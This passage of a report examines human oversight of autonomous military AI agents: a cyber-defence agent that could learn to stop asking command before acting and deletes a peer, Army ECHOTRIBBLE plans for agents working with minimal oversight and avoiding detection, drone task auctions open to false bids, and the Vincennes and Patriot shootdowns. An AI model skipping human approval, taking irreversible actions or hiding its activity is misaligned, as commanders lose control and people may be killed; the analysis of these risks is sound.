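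They also worry that Blue-17 might learn that requests to Blue-C2 are "generally fruitless" and stop making them. One of the learning methods that Kott and colleagues sketch shows how this could happen. The agent stores past episodes, each a series of actions with a score for the outcome. It looks for an episode that began with the actions it has just taken and, if the score was high enough, repeats the rest. In their example, the agent requires a score of at least 0.75, finds a matching episode that scored 0.83 and adopts its remaining two actions as the new plan.

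In the 28-second scenario, this method could train the agent to stop asking command and its peers before acting. Asking command produced nothing, and asking the peers produced one suspicious message. Acting alone defeated Red-35, and De Lucia and colleagues would reward the agent for that success. Unless the score also gives credit for asking, an agent that skips both requests saves almost ten seconds and scores at least as well. Developers could prevent this by requiring the agent to ask, under a rule that learning cannot alter, or by switching off learning during missions, which Release 2.0 offers as an option, but neither change would make the agent wait for an answer.

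### The case for acting at machine speed

De Lucia and colleagues expect the battlefield to contain far more networked devices than people to watch them, and attacks too fast for humans to respond to. An enemy could also exploit a rule that forbids agents to act without approval. If silence counts as refusal, jamming the link to their human operators would disable the whole defence.

The US Army's wargame of 27 April 2026 started from the same concern. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the scenario as a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to launch attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said there might be "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in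 peacetime. The organisers built the speed of the attacks into the scenario, so the exercise did not test whether people would be too slow.

The need to act fast is a good reason to contain a threat, but a weaker reason to destroy it. Blue-17 had to isolate Red-35 fast, and a person could have reversed that step later. Blue-17 could have quarantined Blue-23 just as fast and left the deletion to a person. Quarantine also has drawbacks, especially if the device carries a unit's only radio link, but a person could undo a mistaken quarantine.

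### What US Army Cyber Command is planning

The Army's nearest current counterpart to Blue-17 is Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that defend its networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents are to take in data from the Army's sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. An Army official quoted in the article worried that vulnerable agents would give attackers a new target. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

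Another programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, is mainly for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept on 19 October, describes documents that Army Cyber Command prepared for potential contractors. The command wants agents that find their own way through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or completely, or deleting it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous".

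The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the effort with the command's technology centre, states on its website that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Stanciuc's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026). Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented their ideas, and on 8 October the organisers chose one, which they have not named. Slides from a June event give a prototype date of around 23 November, but there was still no contract when Stanciuc wrote on 20 October. The slides also show the software copying itself to other devices on a network. Kott and colleagues would allow an agent to do this only between friendly computers.

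ECHOTRIBBLE is also meant to work on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog summary of Biddle's article, adds that the agents would report back as little as possible to avoid detection. Losing contact with command is an emergency for Blue-17 but would be normal for these agents. People would have to exercise most of their control before launch, by setting the targets and the conditions for attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover cyber tools, so any duty to set those limits would have to come from elsewhere.

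A commander who approves a target in advance chooses the goal but still delegates the plan for reaching it to the agent. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asked what would happen if an agent went through a US water utility because the adversary was operating from there, and took the utility down too.

Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to *Bot Mutiny*. A week earlier, its commander, General Eubank, had told an Army conference, speaking of agents in general, that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). In August he had said that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had released no agents "to assume risk on their own behalf" (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals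 AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). In April, the inter-service US Cyber Command had also ruled out fully autonomous deployment (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

These statements describe current practice, which Eubank expects to change. His staff train agents in a sandbox, check their work and then let them into the Army's network. So far no agent had strayed, he said, and the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", Lawrence reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). After the April wargame, he had warned that the Army would fall behind if AI only assisted people, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

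A governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. This adds a human decision that the 28-second scenario lacks, though the board approves types of work in advance rather than each action. Neither Ceder nor Lawrence reports what an agent must demonstrate to the board or do if it loses contact with its supervisors.

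## Dividing tasks by auction, with a worked example

The NATO group left open how its agents would divide up a larger plan. Roboticists already had a method for this, in which the machines hold an auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes one for fleets of autonomous vehicles with no central planner. Each vehicle bids a score for how well it could do a task, and the highest bidder takes the task.

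In the simpler of their two versions, each vehicle takes at most one task. The other version, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), lets each vehicle queue several tasks. CBBA is still a common starting point for new work, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the field.

### How the bidding works

Each drone starts with a list of tasks and a score function, a formula that turns the drone's situation into a number for each task. A common formula reduces a task's value for every minute the drone needs to get there. If jamming a radar is worth 10 points and that value falls 5% a minute, a drone two minutes away scores about 9 and a drone seven minutes away scores about 7.

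Each drone also keeps a table of the highest bid it has received for every task, with the name of the bidder. The auction then alternates between two phases.

In the bidding phase, a drone without a task looks for tasks where its own score beats the highest bid in its table. It picks the one where its score is highest, bids that score and enters itself in the table as the winner.

In the consensus phase, drones within radio range exchange tables. If a neighbour's table has a higher bid for a task, the drone copies that bid into its own table. If the drone had claimed that task, it gives the task up and bids again in the next round. A fixed rule settles ties. Bids pass from neighbour to neighbour, so two drones out of range of each other can still settle a conflict through the drones between them.

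In the bundle version, a drone adds tasks to its list one at a time and scores each new task as if it will also do those already on the list. If a higher bidder takes one of its tasks, the drone must therefore also release every task it added after it.

### Three drones and three tasks

Three drones, A, B and C, have to jam a radar, strike a target and watch the area. Each can do one task, and all three are in radio range of one another. Their scores are:

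| Drone | Jam | Strike | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In the first round, A bids 9 for jamming, B bids 7 for jamming and C bids 6 for watching. The drones exchange tables, and B gives up jamming because A's bid is higher. In the second round, B's bid of 4 for watching would lose to C's 6, so B bids 3 for the strike, which nobody else has bid for, and gets it. Nothing changes after that, and the total score is 9 + 3 + 6 = 18.

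A central computer that checked all six ways to share out the three tasks would find a better one, in which A strikes, B jams and C watches, for a total of 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. To get there from the auction's result, A and B would have to swap tasks, with A losing one point and B gaining four. But the algorithm has no step that proposes a swap, and A's bid gives only its score for jamming, not how little A would lose by giving that task up.

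The auction also gave the strike to the drone least suited to it. If the strike score reflects how well a drone can see the target and how precise its weapon is, the team is attacking with the worst means available, despite the legal duty to take precautions.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones settle on an assignment in which no two of them hold the same task. They do so even when their maps of the battlefield differ, because they compare only their bids. If B's map puts the radar in the wrong place, B's bid will be wrong, but all three drones will still agree on which one jams.

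The number of rounds also has an upper limit, which is the number of tasks the team can take on multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two drones farthest apart. Three drones in direct contact need at most 3 × 1 = 3 rounds, and in the example they needed two. Twenty drones in a chain, with one task each, could need 20 × 19 = 380 rounds. The proof assumes that the drones exchange tables in step and that the network doesn't change during the exchanges.

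The third guarantee is a total score of at least half the best possible. The auction in the example reached 18 out of 21, or 86%. An auction does worse when one drone is good at everything. Suppose one drone scores 10 and 9 for two tasks, and another scores 9 and 0. The first drone takes the first task and the second drone gets the other, for a total of 10, but swapping the tasks would give 18. If both scores of 9 were closer to 10, the auction's total would be closer to half the best possible.

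This guarantee holds only if scores are accurate and show "diminishing marginal gain", meaning that adding a task to the plan never makes another task more valuable. Military tasks often break the second condition. For example, a strike on a defended target is worth far more once another drone has jammed the radar. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that the guarantee of half no longer holds when tasks depend on one another like this, and that the drones may also fail to agree on a plan.

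### Making drone A undiscoverable

Suppose the C2 node uses the power in NATO's design to hide A from its peers, and the drones hold the auction again. B bids 7 for jamming and has no rival. C bids 6 for watching, as before. Both now have a task, so neither is left to strike. The order to hide A has therefore cancelled the strike, although it contained no instruction about it. If A carries on with its old plan, A and B will both jam the same radar.

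Hiding either of the other drones would cancel the strike too:

| Drones in the auction | Jam | Strike | Watch | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | B | C | 18 |
| B and C | B | nobody | C | 13 |
| A and C | A | nobody | C | 15 |
| A and B | A | nobody | B | 13 |

Reversing the order is more dangerous. When A reappears, its 9 beats B's 7, and B turns to the only open task, the strike. A technician who puts A back on the network after a malware scare therefore sends B to attack, perhaps without knowing that a strike was on the list. If B needs permission to fire, an officer will receive its request, but won't be able to see from the auction that B made it because A became visible again.

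The switch works differently if each drone can take two tasks and the scores add up. With all three drones visible, A jams and strikes, C watches, and B gets no task. With A hidden, B jams and C both watches and strikes, so the attack still goes ahead but a different drone carries it out.

The outcome also depends on whether hiding a drone erases its bids from its peers' tables. If B's table still lists A's bid of 9 for jamming, B will treat the task as taken and keep the strike. The plan changes only if that bid is erased. Release 2.0 does not specify whether it should be, so one contractor's switch could change the plan while another's, built from the same document, leaves it unchanged.

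### Split networks and old bids

A broken radio link can change the plan in the same way without any order. If enemy jamming cuts A off from B and C, each group holds its own auction. A jams, B jams, C watches and nobody strikes. The two plans conflict with each other, although neither contains a conflict of its own. The limit on rounds no longer applies, because no chain of drones connects the two groups. Once the link returns, the drones compare bids and B gives up the jamming task, unless it has already acted.

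Duplicated jamming wastes a drone, but a duplicated strike could kill people. If the strike were the only task on the list, each side would send a drone, and the two drones would each fire a missile at the target. A commander who had weighed the likely civilian harm from one missile would have approved a smaller attack than the one carried out.

Out-of-date information causes the opposite problem. If the enemy shoots A down, A's bid of 9 for jamming stays in the other drones' tables, and neither B nor C can outbid it. B flies on to strike while the radar is still working. Developers can make bids expire, but then a drone that is only temporarily out of contact loses its task to a neighbour.

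In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) had four simulated robots divide ten targets before any of them moved. One method they tested was an asynchronous form of CBBA, in which the robots do not have to exchange messages in step. They counted an allocation as stable if it covered every target exactly once and then did not change for more than ten rounds. The algorithm reached a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials with perfect links, but in only 9 with half of the messages lost. In another 26 of the trials with lost messages, it found a complete allocation at some point, but the allocation did not remain stable.

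One likely reason is that the robots in this version send only changes to their tables. If a message about a change gets lost, its sender may not repeat it. Constant repetition would help, but Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) observe in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* that CBBA's demand for continuous communication can itself cause congestion and lost messages. Their version, which transmits only when certain events occur, cut the number of messages by up to 52% without lowering the quality of the solution. Fewer transmissions would also help drones stay hidden from an enemy, though each lost message would matter more.

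Two other methods in Lott and Honary's test gave a stable allocation in all 100 trials, even with half of the messages lost. In one, each robot uses its own data to work out the best division for the whole team, then takes its own share without bidding. This worked because every robot began with the same complete list of targets and positions. Drones in combat will rarely have identical data, and a drone hidden from its peers would be missing from their calculations.

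Lost messages caused fewer problems once the robots started moving and could revise their plans. Across 24 kinds of degraded link, the longest route under the asynchronous bundle algorithm averaged about 27 steps, roughly 10% more than under the best method. Robots also visited some targets twice. These results are tolerable for a survey but are a poor guide to how the method would perform with weapons.

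In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary tested how many tasks each robot should be allowed to queue. They ran 300 scenarios with perfect links and again with a quarter of the messages lost. Losing messages increased the team's total travel by 19.7% when each robot held one task at a time, and by 64.7% when each could hold up to twelve. They suggest that longer queues leave more outdated commitments uncorrected. A limit of twelve gave the shortest total travel with perfect links, but a limit of two was best when messages were lost. A force that chose its drones' task limit on a training range with reliable links could therefore have the wrong limit for battle.

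### False bids and honest mistakes

The algorithm accepts every bid as true. Suppose the enemy has captured C and makes it bid 10 for the strike, which C will not carry out. A takes jamming and B, which cannot beat 10, takes watching. The tables now show all three tasks covered, with a total of 9 + 10 + 4 = 23. That is higher than the total for the best plan under honest bids, but nobody will strike, and the real total is 13. The assignment is still free of conflicts, so the guarantee against conflicts does not reveal the false bid.

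A false bid for a harmless task can also redirect an attack. If C bids 10 for jamming instead, A loses that task and moves to its next best, the strike. The enemy has then sent A to attack with no jammer to protect it, and did not need to tamper with A's software.

C would still pass authentication, so its peers would have to notice that it did not do what it promised.

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, tested a similar fraud on a simulated taxi fleet, using real request data from San Francisco. Some taxis falsely reported being at the passenger's location, won the job and never turned up. In one set of runs, 15 such taxis joined 35 honest ones. The researchers repeated the four-day simulation 100 times.

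The study compared a dispatcher that could reassign taxis until pickup with ones that kept to their first assignment. Free reassignment was especially vulnerable to liars who knew where the honest taxis were and how the dispatcher worked, because each new lie could pull honest taxis away from passengers they were already driving towards. Fixed assignments prevented this but let a liar block a passenger's request until it expired. The number of waiting passengers stayed steady because those who gave up left the queue, so an overseer who watched only the queue would have seen nothing wrong. Drones that hold their own auction, without a central dispatcher like this fleet's, might be even less likely to spot a pattern of broken promises.

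Agents can also make bad bids without intending to deceive, because they misjudge their own abilities. In *MarketBench* (2026), Fradkin and Krishnan asked six language models, all since superseded, to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software tasks and how much computing they would need. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates of its chance of success averaged 92.9% and GPT-5.2's averaged 63.2%, but each model completed 80.6% of the tasks. When the researchers turned the estimates into bids, Gemini won 84.6% of its simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Gemini had also badly underestimated its computing costs, which lowered its bids further.

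In these auctions, each model bid against a random price limit rather than against other models. The result still matters for any auction that relies on bidders to assess themselves, because an overconfident bidder can win tasks just as a skilled one can. Telling the models about their past performance made their estimates more accurate but left the average profit almost unchanged. Overconfidence is less of a problem for drones whose score is mostly a distance than for agents that have to judge how well they would handle an unfamiliar job.

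### Human judgement in the auction

People influence the auction's result beforehand, through the score function, the list of permitted tasks and the limits on reassignment, but no person chooses which agent wins a task. Each of these three settings can include part of a judgement about proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

Designers could subtract points from the score for civilian harm. B's score of 3 for the strike might then be 8 points for military value minus 5 for the danger to people nearby. B would still get the task, because no other drone is free to bid. In this auction, a low score makes a drone less likely to win against rivals, but it does not stop an attack when there are no rivals.

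A minimum score would stop it. If the strike required a score of at least 5, B could not bid. C could, but it has already taken the watching task, so the strike would not happen. That may well be the right outcome, but the designers would have to set the minimum long before anyone knew who was standing near the target.

Subtraction also fixes how much military advantage is treated as equal to a civilian life. The law sets no such equivalence and requires a judgement about the particular attack, based on what its planners know at the time. A score is useful for ranking two ways of attacking the same target by the harm each is likely to cause, but it cannot determine whether the harm from either would be excessive.

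An agent's score for one task can also affect who is assigned another. If an engineer lowered A's jamming score from 9 to 7.5 because of a weak battery, A would bid for the strike instead, and B would jam. Lawyers who reviewed only the strike scores would miss that the battery correction had changed who attacks.

The list of permitted tasks is better suited to outright bans. A commander can leave off every target near a hospital, or allow strikes only in one area and before a certain hour. But a list treats everything on it as equally acceptable. "Strike the radar" may be lawful at noon and excessive ten minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside it. The entry also doesn't specify which drone will attack. The commander may have approved it with A's weapon in mind, but the auction could send B with a larger one. An entry could name the drone, the weapon and an expiry time, but each condition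 reduces the flexibility that the auction was meant to provide.

Limits on reassignment address that last problem. In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose that robots may move to roles with fewer powers on their own but need a human operator's signature to move to roles with more. Under this rule, B could drop the strike and start jamming without a signature. When A reappeared on the network, B could not return to the strike until an operator signed its request. The system also caps the total increase in a robot's powers, so that many small increases cannot add up to a large one, and keeps a signed record of the reason for each change.

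Qin and colleagues tested this in simulation with up to 100 robots. The checks added between a few milliseconds and a little over ten, and the system rejected all four kinds of attack they tried, including forged operator signatures. Those times cover only the computing. An armed force would also have to make sure that a person was signing, not a program holding that person's key.

The system also confirms which sensor sent a report, but not whether the report is true. Even a move to a safer role needs other robots to acknowledge it, to guard against captured robots. By the paper's formula, a fleet of 100 would need 67 acknowledgements, so if jamming split the fleet in half, neither half could approve such a move.

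A rule like this can ensure that someone reconsiders the attack when the attacker changes. That person must still make the judgement, and the rule does not apply to changes that involve no reassignment, such as the arrival of the bus.

### One operator, many aircraft

During a mission, humans only supervise. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied this in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE* explains that most military drones need a dedicated pilot, a sensor operator and supporting analysts, which limits how many a force can fly. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests in Arizona in which drones shared information, planned together and allocated mission objectives among themselves.

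The final demonstration combined real Tigershark drones with simulated targets and threats. It consisted of four runs under deliberately difficult conditions, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies* (2019). The programme manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, said that existing procedures required at least one operator for each drone and that CODE allowed one operator to command several.

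OFFSET, another DARPA programme, involved more robots and aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. In its last field exercise, in 2021, one person directed a swarm of about 100 robots and completed the missions, although estimates of that person's workload often exceeded the overload threshold.

An operator can command a hundred robots by giving orders to groups and leaving software to divide the work. The operator can follow the mission as a whole without knowing why a particular robot has a particular task. In the three-drone example, a display showing "jam, strike, watch: assigned" would be correct but would not reveal that the least suitable drone had been given the strike.

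CODE also changed what drones do when the radio link fails. Previously, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). Operators therefore knew what it would do next. With CODE, the drones carry on towards the objective and adapt to new targets and threats together. Operators still know the objective, but the drones may have reassigned every task since the last message.

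## Two earlier cases: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

An operator who supervises networked machines depends on what the displays show, and two air-defence cases show how badly that dependence can go wrong. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries recorded in detail how software can shape a decision that formally belongs to a person, although neither system negotiated plans or divided tasks as the agents in the earlier sections do.

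### How the Vincennes tracked the airliner

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a US Navy combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles and can follow several hundred aircraft at once. The computer keeps a record, called a track, for each aircraft under a four-digit number. A radio data link shares the tracks among ships so that everyone can use the same number for the same aircraft.

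Aegis tracks aircraft but does not identify their type, and people control the missile launch. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one operator tried more than twenty times to assign a fire-control radar to the airliner. The system did not accept the command until another officer had completed the authorisation, and the captain also had to turn a firing key.

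On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airport that fighters also used. The airliner stayed inside its airway, climbed steadily and transmitted the correct civilian code, but the crew still identified it as an F-14 fighter.

The mistake began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a radio query and receives a coded reply. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, but his IFF equipment did not follow it and kept monitoring the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a military code there, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed the code to the airliner. The ship's main computer never attached that code to the airliner's track.

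Ships in the Gulf had standing instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which made the mistake easier to accept. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the F-14 label stayed.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up most of his attention. Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War* that the ship sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. The official inquiry thought that the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency. It also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

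In the last half-minute, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing through 12,000 feet. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the officer advising him on air threats did not check the figure on his own console. Rogers turned the firing key when the airliner was about ten nautical miles away.

### One track number, two aircraft

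The official timeline also contains a sequence of events that the inquiry did not treat as a cause. The times are in GMT.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The Vincennes detects the airliner, and its system reports it as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131; Aegis merges the two tracks and keeps 4131 |
| 06:51 | The British destroyer HMS Manchester sends a track of a friendly strike aircraft, also numbered 4474 |
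| 06:52 | An operator on the Vincennes calls up track 4474 for five seconds |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The merger worked as its designers intended. The computer recognised that two ships had detected the same aircraft and removed the duplicate. But Dotterway (1992) points out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* that it did not alert anyone that the airliner's number had changed. Three minutes later, the old number belonged to an aircraft more than 100 miles away.

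Dotterway, a US Air Force officer studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed Rogers for this thesis. By Rogers's account, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles from the ship. An operator then typed in 4474 instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. Rogers was told that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, but those readings were for a US Navy A-6 over the Gulf of Oman.

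The ship's recordings support part of this account. The track the operator called up at 06:52 was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. During that minute the airliner was between about 8,000 and 10,500 feet and flying at around 360 knots. Somebody on the Vincennes therefore looked at the wrong aircraft's data at a time that roughly fits the account.

The recordings do not show that those data reached Rogers. Dotterway found no testimony in the official report from the person at that console, and the question about 4474 comes from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the network. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so it could not have supplied the false altitude reports that continued until launch. It might still have persuaded the crew that the aircraft was diving, and they may then have heard what they expected.

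The crew's memories cannot settle the matter. One crew member recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but investigators calculated that it was at that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

### Stress or bad data

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, put more weight on the crew's state of mind. Navy medical specialists advised him that stress may have led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The inquiry also offered a simpler possibility, that he had read out the falling distance and his listeners took it for altitude. Ranges of eleven, then ten, then nine miles can easily be mistaken for altitudes falling a thousand feet at a time.

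Fogarty's report accepted that Aegis had worked as designed, and said that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. It ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131. But 4131 was the airliner's new number, and the later explanation concerns its old one. None of the report's three recommendations for changes to Aegis dealt with track numbers.

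Dotterway concluded that stress mattered less than the US Department of Defense had supposed, but he also described the track number as only a small part of the explanation. A later paper, *The Vicennes incident*, presents the confusion of track numbers as a possible explanation. Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, states it as fact, but the evidence better supports treating it as a possibility.

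The two explanations are compatible, since a frightened crew is more likely to accept a wrong answer that confirms its fears. But they lead to different remedies. Training may help a crew cope with stress, but even a calm Rogers would not have known that the number 4474 now referred to a different aircraft. An alert on the operator's screen could have revealed the change.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correcting any of these errors would have saved the airliner. He argued that even without the F-14 label, it would still have been an assumed hostile flying towards a ship in combat and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, the standing instruction to assume the worst mattered more than the mistakes that followed. But he was also defending the Navy's conduct, and a report that the aircraft was climbing like an airliner would at least have given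 Rogers a reason to wait.

Another ship, the frigate Sides, had better information. Some of its crew recalled recognising a civilian flight and telling the officer in charge of their combat centre, who did not remember being told. Cox writes that the frigate's commander, David Carlson, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. In the US Naval Institute's account, Carlson realised this only as the wreckage came down. According to the official report, he judged the aircraft to be no threat before the launch. Whichever account is right, the network passed the Sides's track number to the Vincennes automatically, but someone would have had to report the crew's doubts by radio.

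### The Tornado that gave no reply

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 Iraq war its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its software went further than that of Aegis by classifying each object it tracked and, as MIT Technology Review describes, displaying the classifications to the crew as icons.

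On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The first was the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which included the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were based on the many such missiles in use around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them.

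The Tornado should have replied in an encrypted mode, and the battery's equipment for sending queries in that mode was working. But the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The cockpit gave no warning of the fault, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home with a broken IFF.

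A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have saved the aircraft, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this poor link might explain the missing codes. The link also deprived the crew of the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The lack of communications equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that seemed independent.

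Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) recounts. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

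The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The board found three main weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly forces. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and relied on crews trained to trust the software.

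That method suited a heavy missile attack, when people would not have time to examine every target. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the batteries engaged nine missiles. If the software had detected every missile and mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The same software would look far more reliable in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

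Crews had little practice in noticing the difference. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had deteriorated. The British board likewise found that crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. Such training encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

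### When silence counts as evidence

An IFF query works much like discovery in NATO's design for cyber-defence agents. In both, a machine sends a query and uses the reply to decide how to treat whatever is there. A missing reply can mean an enemy, a broken transmitter, the wrong codes or an order to stay silent. Patriot's software treated it as a sign of an enemy missile, so a friendly aircraft that could not identify itself became a target.

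The order to make agents undiscoverable could have the same result. A hidden agent would still read files and send some traffic, and another agent might notice this activity but be unable to identify its source. If the second agent's software treated unidentified activity as hostile, it could attack an agent that command had hidden to protect it. In the 28-second scenario, Blue-17 removed a friendly agent after a single reply with an invalid signature, and a hidden agent would send no reply.

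The Tornado's crew also did not know that they were invisible to their own side. An agent could be in the same position if command hid it without telling it, or if a fault stopped its replies. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, a check that would suit agents too. He also wanted the cockpit warning to work for every type of IFF failure.

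Flight 655 is a different case because its transponder answered correctly the whole time. The Vincennes crew gave its civilian code little weight, since any aircraft can send one, including a fighter posing as an airliner. Being discoverable protects an agent only if others believe its answers. The reuse of the airliner's old track number suggests a further precaution. If command hides an agent, it should keep that agent's name reserved, because peers might otherwise mistake the next agent with that name for the hidden one.

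The comparison with negotiating agents is limited. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had delegated part of the work of describing the situation, but not planning or task allocation. A mistaken label on their screens led to one decision, which a person had to make. Among negotiating agents, the same mistake could change several agents' tasks before a person saw any of it. However, agents could query a silent peer again or compare information with others in far less time than Rogers had. Both cases are also known disasters, and the inquiries did not count how often crews had correctly doubted their displays.

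### Who answered for the deaths

Fogarty found that no US personnel had been negligent or culpable in the loss of Flight 655. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed about Rogers but criticised the officer who had advised him on air threats. That officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console.

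Crist's endorsement reported one administrative censure. In a memorandum, the defence secretary told Crist to withdraw it, and the US Department of Defense released the memorandum with the censured person's name blacked out. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the officer whom the inquiry faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

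The first public account of the shootdown was also unreliable. Crowe had announced that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty's report contradicted both claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe had also said that the Vincennes was in international waters, and later admitted that it had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. He still held that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

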